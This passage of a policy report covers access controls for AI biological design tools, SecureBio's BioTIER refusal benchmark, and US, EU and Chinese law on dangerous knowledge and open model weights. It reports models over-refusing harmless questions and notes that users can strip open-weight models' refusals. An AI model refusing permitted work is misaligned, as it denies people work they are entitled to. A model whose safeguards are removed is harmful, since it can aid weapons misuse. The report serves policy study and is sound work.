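Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. They propose stricter checks for riskier tools and for users who want the whole model instead of hosted access.

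| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

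Under this scheme, an application would go roughly as follows:

1. **The developer rates the tool.** A model that only predicts whether two proteins interact would be at level 1. A model trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data would be at level 4.
2. **The user applies.** For the full version of a level 2 tool, the user gives a working email address or phone number and names an institution or relevant group.
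3. **A reviewer checks the application.** At level 3, the reviewer might ask for government identification or a video call, and look for publications or other signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the reviewer also checks the project's funding or oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows about it.
4. **The developer or a hosting platform decides.** Some of the work can be automatic, but one of the people interviewed wanted a human to judge the evidence, because applicants' circumstances differ so much.
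5. **The host keeps records.** It can log how many requests a user makes, flag unusual ones, ask the user about them and refuse to answer. Someone who downloads the full model leaves no such record, so the developer has to rely on a licence, which at levels 3 and 4 should forbid passing the model on.
6. **A refused applicant appeals.** Carter and Butchello ask for transparent and consistently applied criteria, which a fair appeal would need. The reviewer should give a reason, accept other evidence and pass the case to someone who did not make the first decision.

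Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 tool is a broad model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences without experimental validation. Developers often let anyone download such models, but this framework would require them to identify each person first.

Some access controls already exist. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

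The main practical obstacle is that few universities can afford to do this well. A student who builds a model may graduate two years later, and nobody may be left to answer applications. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that host many tools and check users on the developers' behalf. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has promised such a platform for its own tools. Journals would also have to cooperate, since many require authors to release their data and code to everyone.

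### BioTIER and graded answers

Developers can also use checks on users to decide which questions a chatbot answers. SecureBio's *BioTIER*, published in July 2026, has 542 test questions in three sets. The first has 249 questions on a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio recommends that models refuse to answer these for almost everyone and that developers remove material on these topics from training data. The second has 149 questions about dual-use research, which models should answer only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some sound alarming, and models should answer them for anyone.

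SecureBio tested 52 models as an unverified member of the public would use them. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the first two sets. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but the model that refused the largest share of dangerous questions also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly on subjects close to the boundary between the two. A model can become stricter without this side effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the restricted questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed.

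One model's refusals offer little protection if another model will answer the same questions. The most permissive model answered 95% of the restricted questions. SecureBio counted any substantive answer, whether or not it was correct, so this figure doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

Open-weight models cannot apply the middle grade because a downloaded model cannot verify who is using it. A hosting company can check that a user is a virologist and then allow more questions. Unless the sensitive material is kept in a separate library for checked researchers, the developer of an open-weight model must train it either to refuse dual-use questions from everyone, including vaccine researchers, or to answer them for everyone. The best open-weight model in the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the restricted questions, and users can remove those refusals.

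### Legitimate users without an institution

Most of these schemes rely on affiliation because it is easy to check. An institution can confirm who someone is, supervise their work and investigate a complaint, but it can't confirm their intentions. The Army scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed almost any such check.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a tool, and 500 of them have no institutional affiliation. Two applicants intend harm, one with a university post and one among the 500. Requiring an affiliation would exclude 499 harmless people to stop one attacker, and the other, who probably has better training and equipment, would still get access. Stopping one attacker might justify excluding 499 people if the tool could contribute to a pandemic. It would not if the tool's risk were modest, especially if another check could stop the same person.

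Some groups would be refused more often than others. People interviewed for Carter and Butchello's framework warned that tests of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over new or unconventional ones, particularly in poorer countries. A reviewer in Boston will recognise a famous university but may never have heard of a good public health laboratory in a small African country. The two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology could have shown a university email address, but they had no publications when they began. A community laboratory may have neither a university email domain nor a grants office.

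Foreign scientists might also not trust a platform run by the US government, or might be unable to use it. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes restrictions that governments would impose or support, so governments would also have to deal with these fears. The paper calls for governments to ensure that security rules do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries.

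Excluding unaffiliated people could also make accidents more likely. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and poorly funded laboratories that may work with dangerous materials outside the usual safety systems. They mean no harm, but AI may increase their number and ambition. If a managed platform refuses them, they can often use an open tool instead, without training or anyone to notice a mistake.

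### Other ways to establish trust

Under Carter and Butchello's framework, a reviewer can accept membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation, as evidence of affiliation. The reviewer could therefore approve a member of a community laboratory who has no university address. Several other checks could replace affiliation or add to it.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
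| Institutional affiliation | Somebody employs or supervises the applicant | Excludes independents and admits insiders |
| Training certificate | The applicant knows the risks and rules | A malicious person can pass a course |
| Sponsor | A trusted person or group will vouch for the applicant | Favours people with good connections |
| Project approval | The applicant has a plausible need for the tool | Slow, and a false purpose can look convincing |

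Training certificates are the fairest of these if the course is free, online and available in several languages. They also help prevent accidents, because an honest beginner may not know what is dangerous. But they are almost no evidence of a person's intent, so a certificate should not be enough to get access to a high-risk tool.

Sponsorship replaces some of the accountability that an institution provides. An established scientist, a funder or a community laboratory could vouch for a newcomer and agree to answer questions if something looks wrong. Sponsors would take the role more seriously if they risked losing their own access, but too harsh a penalty would make them sponsor only people they know well. A platform could help by keeping a panel of volunteer sponsors who interview applicants without connections.

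Project approval comes closest to checking whether someone needs the tool. It treats a hobbyist and a professor equally, at least in principle, and it can limit access to one purpose and a fixed period. But it takes the most work, and reviewers can judge only the stated purpose. Anthropic's filters let the poxvirus application through for this reason. *BioTIER* adds that people may share or fake credentials, and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

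No check identifies intent reliably, so it makes sense to give applicants whose intent is unclear limited access instead of refusing them. Hosted access is often the best way to do this. In Carter and Butchello's framework, anyone may use a hosted level 2 tool, including independent researchers who could not download it. Users also don't need a powerful computer, which matters most in poorer countries. The host can watch for misuse and withdraw access later, so it can approve people it knows less about.

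Hosted access does not suit some researchers, who need the weights to check a published result, study how the model works or handle confidential data. For a medium-risk tool, a certificate and a sponsor could reasonably replace an affiliation. For the few high-risk tools, everyone who wants the weights, whatever their affiliation, should have to justify a specific project and have a second person confirm it. An independent researcher could meet the same standard if reviewers accepted a community laboratory's safety officer as the second person.

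## How law and science policy separate open research from controlled knowledge

Governments were deciding which scientific knowledge to control long before anyone could download an AI model. They have considered what the information is about, whether it is already public, what harm is foreseeable, and what the person sharing it intends. Governments wrote most of their rules for documents, experiments and weapons, so it is often unclear how the rules apply to model weights.

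| Test | Example of a rule | Case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | US "restricted data" on nuclear weapons | *The Progressive* magazine, 1979 | Outsiders can work out the secret from public sources |
| Publication status | US export rules | Encryption code exported as printed books, 1997 | Publishing something can end control over it |
| Foreseeable harm | Dual-use research policies | The bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Experts disagree about the harm |
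| Purpose | Weapons treaties and criminal law | A US soldier who shared bomb-making instructions, 2020 | Misses a general release by someone with no harmful intent |

### A hydrogen bomb article and the limits of secrecy

Most government secrets exist because an official decided to classify them, but under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, unless the government has declassified it. A private citizen who worked out a bomb design at home could in theory create a state secret. In *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), a media lawyer explained that the government only has to show that the information fits the legal definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the act requires. It does not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

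In 1979 the government tested this theory on *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a former Air Force pilot who had an economics degree and had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews because he thought secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data, but the magazine refused.

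On 9 March, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication of the article. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the article could do the country grave and irreparable harm (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*; Warren, 1979).

The magazine then argued that the secret was already public. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union had found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at Los Alamos. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government reclassified the reports and closed the library. It also classified a letter in which physicists told a senator where to find the supposed secret in public sources, and seven newspapers then printed the letter. Warren refused to lift the injunction, and part of his opinion was secret.

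In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed another letter about the bomb, this one by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and the magazine ran the article in November. Because the government gave up, no appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allows information to be secret from birth.

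Two people without training in weapons science had therefore worked out roughly what the government was trying to hide. Such failures of nuclear secrecy are tolerable because a design is of little use without fissile material.

In biology the failures would matter more, and restricting knowledge by subject would also hinder more legitimate work. Few civilians need to know how to design a hydrogen bomb, but vaccine developers, doctors and farmers all use facts about dangerous viruses. The United States has no biological equivalent of restricted data.

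The nuclear rule could in principle apply to AI. The legal definition of restricted data depends on its content, so a chatbot that worked out a weapon design from harmless textbooks might produce it. It is much less clear whether the model's weights would count too.

### Research that stays open unless someone classifies it

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. President Reagan settled the dispute largely in the universities' favour with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House promised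 that the products of this research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would classify the work.

This rule lets scientists know before they start a project whether they may discuss it. They may do so until the government decides that the project is secret. However, the directive still allows restrictions that Congress has written into other laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported academics' relief but warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole for the administration.

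NSDD-189 protects some AI developers much better than others. A university group that builds a biological design model with a federal grant and publishes the results is doing fundamental research. Most of the work behind a leading company's language model is proprietary research or industrial development, which the directive excludes, so the company has to rely on export law instead.

### How publishing something can end control over it

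The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They do not apply to most unclassified technology and software that is "published". The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, counts technology or software as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript that a scientist sends to a foreign journal, if the scientist intends it to become public.

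This rule makes sense because requiring Americans to get a licence to send information abroad achieves nothing once anyone in the world can read it. But it also means that whether sharing information is legal can depend on how many people receive it. Emailing a controlled file to one foreign colleague may require a licence, while publishing it for the whole world may not.

People have deliberately used this kind of distinction to get around controls. In the 1990s, US rules restricted the export of strong encryption software in electronic form but not in printed books. The makers of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code on thousands of pages and exported the books legally. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program, so the control delayed foreign users only for as long as the scanning took.

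Publishing information could remove it from export controls even if the publication was improper. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 CFR Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2011), covers a scientist whose grant required Department of Energy clearance for a paper. If the scientist published without clearance, the export rules would not apply to the paper, but the scientist could face punishment under other laws.

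### What the publication exemption means for weights

The current rule does not mention model weights. If weights count as software or technology, a developer who posts them for anyone to download and pass on has probably published them, so the general export rules no longer apply. A short-lived US rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it also did not apply to published weights.

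Excluding published material from export rules creates a bad incentive for weights that the rules would otherwise control. Suppose a developer uses managed access, giving a dangerous biological model to ten vetted foreign laboratories that promise not to pass it on. Because the promise restricts further dissemination, the model doesn't count as published, and the developer may need an export licence for each laboratory. If the developer instead posts the model on a public website, it may need no licence. Models whose terms allow redistribution only on certain conditions, such as Meta's Llama, are harder to classify as published or unpublished.

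The exemption also rests on the assumption that publication has already made control pointless. That is reasonable when an exporter passes on a textbook somebody else wrote. But when a developer holds the only copies of a model's weights, control is still possible until the developer publishes them, and the exemption rewards publication by lifting the restrictions.

US export rules generally don't control published information, but they make exceptions for some encryption software and for files that make guns. A gun file remains under export control even after someone posts it online if it is ready to put into a 3D printer or similar machine and would produce a complete firearm or its frame or receiver. The exception does not cover an article explaining how such a gun works. Officials could write a similar exception for AI model weights, which would control a finished model but not the paper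 describing it. This would stop law-abiding American companies from publishing such models, but it would not affect copies already abroad or models that foreign companies release.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Dual-use research policies address the harm an experiment or its results could foreseeably do. The best-known dispute began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each submitted a paper about H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people in influenza research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects.

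In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers' conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board wanted the full papers to go separately to scientists and health officials with a good reason to receive them. Many of them monitored wild viruses for dangerous changes and might have used the details. Both journals delayed publication, although the board's advice wasn't binding.

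The plan failed partly because nobody had a system for delivering the missing details. Someone would have had to decide who could see them, and export controls and freedom-of-information law complicated any limited release. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting attended mostly by influenza specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately help someone misuse the research and that the details could help with surveillance. Kawaoka and Fouchier had also described the danger more clearly. Fouchier explained, for example, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenting members, complained that the agenda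 had favoured publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board's reversal shows how uncertain judgements of foreseeable harm can be. Its members reviewed much the same experiments twice within four months and reached opposite conclusions, though they had learned more in between. The lack of a managed-access system also mattered, because once the board could no longer expect a limited release to work, its realistic choices were to publish everything or to withhold the details from people who could use them for defence. Microsoft faced a similar problem with its 2025 study of DNA screening, but by then IBBIS could handle the restricted material.

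The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. The United States, another democracy with similar treaty obligations, exempts papers being submitted to a journal. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

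In March 2012, the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern, which covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents. A 2014 policy required universities to review such work themselves, and guidance in 2017 dealt with research that might create potential pandemic pathogens. A policy of May 2024 combined these rules and covered more agents. It also encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous agents.

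The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that called for a replacement policy and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and was released on 28 July.

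This policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent easier to transmit or harder to treat, and no longer relies mainly on a list of organisms. The federal government will not fund an experiment that could seriously harm society if it is meant to produce one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. If the outcome is only a possibility, an independent body must first review the project. Reviewers can count an "information hazard" as serious harm, so they can consider what readers might do with the results as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

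A rule that defines restricted research by its outcome can cover an organism that nobody thought to list, but it requires researchers to predict their results. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could turn out too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

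Supporters of the new US policy on gain-of-function research think the old rules were too weak. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and notes that it would bar experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. When officials argued in 2012 about whether to publish such work, scientists had already finished it. A ban on funding the experiments avoids that argument because there are no results to publish.

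In late 2026 the policy was only partly in operation. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and universities had until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions were to continue until the guidance and the independent review body were in place.

The policy is enforced through research funding. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal grants for up to five years, and a university that takes federal money for biology must monitor its privately funded work too. The threat of losing grants does not deter a hobbyist who has none. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes a statement in the policy that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require new legislation.

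Most AI work is also outside the ban. Scientists may still use federal money to build computer models and even to design new biological agents with them, as long as the work stays on a computer and involves no country, institution or person on a list of concern. The restrictions begin when a project plans to make the agents it designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, instead of restricting the computer work, a group of government agencies will monitor developments in AI and biology.

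This division makes sense if laboratory work remains the main barrier. But it would let a university publish a model that helps others do what its own scientists are not allowed to do with federal money, and the university could not recall the model.

### Treaties that ban purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not list forbidden organisms. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and the type and amount fit that use. It is therefore legal to keep chlorine for purifying water but not for gassing people.

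A purpose test does not go out of date when science changes. If an AI system designs a new toxin, making it as a weapon is already illegal. Neither convention bans knowledge, presumably because the negotiators knew that banning weapons knowledge would also ban much of medicine. Both encourage countries to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes.

The treaties bind countries, which have to pass laws that apply to individuals. US law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. A separate law of 1999 deals with information. It punishes people who teach others how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or who distribute such information, in either of two situations:

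- The person intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The person gives the information to a particular individual, knowing that this individual intends such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, a US soldier, received 30 months in prison after he gave bomb-making instructions online to people including an undercover FBI agent. The case was straightforward because he had dealt with individuals and discussed possible attacks.

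### Whether the law can reach a release without intent

An ordinary developer that publishes a model's weights meets neither condition. It wants customers, reputation or scientific progress and does not want anyone to commit a violent crime. It may believe that one of its million users will misuse the model, but it doesn't know which one, so it is not knowingly helping a particular criminal. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and advertises the model to would-be attackers would be much easier to prosecute, because the advertisement is evidence of intent.

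Civil cases also suggest that a company is rarely liable as an accomplice just for offering something to everyone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by doing too little to stop the Islamic State from using its service. The court required conscious participation in the wrongdoing. By contrast, an appeals court in 1997 let relatives of murder victims sue Paladin Press, the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But Paladin had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that.

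Negligence law does not require intent, so victims of an attack could argue that a developer had failed to take reasonable care before publishing a model. They would have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the developer was still responsible despite the attacker's choices and any changes others had made to the model. The threat of a lawsuit might make a large company more careful, but it would matter much less to a volunteer with no money, and no company could pay for all the damage caused by a pandemic.

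A legislature can also ban distribution regardless of the distributor's intent. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give digital files for printing a firearm or its parts to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. As worded, the law does not require the sender to intend violence or know of a planned crime. A government could write a similar law to cover the general release of dangerous model weights. But such a law would restrict files because of their subject, and in the United States the publisher could claim a right to free speech.

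### When computer code counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific papers and instruction manuals as well as political speeches. Computer code is harder to classify, because it can explain an idea to a reader and also make a machine do something. Four federal appeals courts have dealt with this problem in different ways.

| Case | What someone wanted to share | What the court decided |
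|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, later withdrawn) | Encryption source code | It is speech, because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas |
| *Junger* (2000) | Encryption source code | It is speech, because programmers can use source code to communicate |
| *Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | It can be speech between programmers, but Congress may restrict what it does |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Printable gun files | It is covered only if the publisher shows an expressive use |

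*Bernstein* is weak support for the claim that code is speech, although people often cite it as proof. Daniel Bernstein, a professor, challenged the requirement that he get a government licence before publishing his encryption program. He won, but the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. Even the withdrawn opinion covered only source code, which people can read, and left open whether the version that runs on a machine is speech.

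The newest decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is the least favourable to publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for printing guns, had challenged New Jersey's law. In February 2026, Judge Krause, writing for the appeals court, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover purely functional code. She observed that robbing a bank is a good way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. She also compared code with aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as technical products even though they convey information.

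The company lost because it did not explain which of its gun files expressed ideas, or how. It had described many kinds of file, including plain text about gun laws, but declined the trial judge's invitation to add the missing facts. The court did not decide that all the files were purely functional. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of claiming free-speech protection, provided that judges find their code expressive enough.

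Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to hear its case. In its *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (Defense Distributed, 2026), it argues that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. Edwards (2026) reported in September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the court had told New Jersey's attorney general to respond. The order doesn't mean the justices have agreed to hear the case.

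### An untested question for model weights

None of these cases involved model weights, and no US court appears to have decided whether publishing them is speech. In the nearest ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. A court could protect a model's output but not the publication of its weights, or the reverse.

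Weights look more like machine code than source code. Nobody can understand an argument by reading billions of numbers, and most people download weights to run the model. But safety researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and scientists publish them so that others can check a result. Under Krause's test, a university that released a model for these reasons would have a better claim than a company that released one as a product. This would be odd from a security standpoint, because both files would be equally useful to an attacker.

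The government could restrict weights even if the First Amendment covers them. In *Corley*, the judges accepted that the DVD program was partly speech but upheld the ban because Congress was targeting what the program did, not any idea in it. Under this standard, called intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important reason, such as preventing a pandemic, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban limited to models with dangerous biological abilities would be easier to defend than one covering all large open models, because most uses of large open models have nothing to do with weapons.

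American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which ban speech before it is published, so a law requiring government approval before release would face a stricter test if judges treated it as one. Punishing a publisher afterwards is easier to justify in court, but it comes too late to prevent model weights from spreading. The government would also have to explain what harm it expects, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices would provide little evidence of that harm.

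## How AI rules in the EU, the United States and China treat open models

Governments have written most of their AI-specific rules since 2023. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess weapons risks whether or not they publish the weights. The US federal government favours open release and relies on voluntary measures, though some states have passed transparency laws. China closely regulates AI services offered to its public but has mostly let developers decide which weights to publish.

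| Jurisdiction | Main duties for an open model | When they start | Who enforces them | Once the weights have spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Copyright policy and summary of training data, plus risk assessment for the most powerful models | When the model goes on the EU market, or earlier for the most powerful | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can order withdrawal, but private copies remain |
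| US, federal | No binding duty to test before release | Does not apply | Nobody | No recall power specific to AI models |
| California | Safety disclosures and incident reports, mainly for the largest developers | At release | The state attorney general | The developer must still report serious incidents |
| China | Security assessment and registration of public services | When someone offers the model to the Chinese public | The Cyberspace Administration | Regulators can act against services in China |

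### What the EU's open-source exemption covers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Act gave developers of models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

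Open-source developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it doesn't require developers to publish the training code, but it still excludes some well-known open-weight models. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and such limits disqualify a model under the Commission's guidelines.

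The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce any risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. This limit makes sense because publishing a model's weights can replace some paperwork but does not make the model less useful to an attacker.

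The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its R1 model, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the EU threshold. R1 was one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, so a developer could apparently build a leading open-weight model without triggering the presumption.

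These rules may not cover biological design models at all. By the same estimate, training the genome model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 calculations, and a model that handles only DNA would probably not count as general-purpose anyway.

### How the code of practice treats weapons

The Act gives little detail on how to assess systemic risk, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act another way. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The CBRN category includes significantly lowering the barriers malicious people face, so it covers help given to untrained people as well as experts.

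Before a signatory to the code has the test results, it must decide how much risk it would accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk and withholds the model if that risk is too high. The code therefore uses an absolute limit as well as comparisons with other models, although each company proposes its own limit.

Signatories must also watch for harm after release, which is difficult once people run a model privately. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges this problem and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. It also suggests monitoring methods that do not require access to anyone's computer, such as collecting incident reports and watching software repositories and public forums. A developer could use these methods to find a dangerous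 altered version that someone had advertised, but not to find a person privately asking an unaltered model about viruses.

### What the Commission can do about a published model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, impose fines and make a developer take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Any company with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces the same €15 million limit.

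The AI Office had few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the Hugging Face attack, it also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October. At that point, the Commission had not found a breach or punished anyone.

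The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic exposed a legal uncertainty that matters even more for open models. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some specialists think it did not apply to the incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. An open-weight developer gives up control of its model when it puts it on the market, so if the Commission waits until then to investigate, it can punish the developer but can't prevent the model from spreading.

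The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold, so the Commission may learn of the model long before it is published. The AI Office could use this time to ask what the developer plans to test and whether it intends to publish the weights, though it would have to act quickly. It would not receive this notice for a model like V3.

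If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a published model, the developer could delete its official copy, close its hosted service and tell business customers to stop using the model, but copies that others had already downloaded would remain. The order would therefore mainly affect companies that obey the law. The Commission can reasonably require developers to withdraw what they still control, but it should not rely on withdrawal to stop people from using the model to make weapons.

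People who alter a model often don't have these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so a person who does it may break other laws but usually doesn't have to carry out the risk assessment that the Act required of the original developer.

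### How US policy came to favour open weights

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of very powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The first ability listed in the order's definition of a dangerous model was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, as the Center for Health Security (2024) noted in comments to the government. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to gain such abilities, which matters for open-weight models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a much lower computing threshold of 10^23 operations, which would have covered Evo 2. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

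Biden's order also asked for advice on open weights. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended against restricting them at that time. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. This was reasonable given the weak evidence in 2024, but it required somebody to decide what evidence would justify restrictions and to act before a dangerous model was public.

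In January 2025, the outgoing US administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. Similarly, signatories to the EU code need not protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download. Keeping the weaker model secret would achieve little. But under both rules, one open release can remove protections from many other models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the export rule and would not enforce it, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect.

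In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported open models more actively. It described them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and hoped American ones would become the standard around the world. It also directed CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including CBRN weapons, but left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

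### The 2026 review and its two gaps

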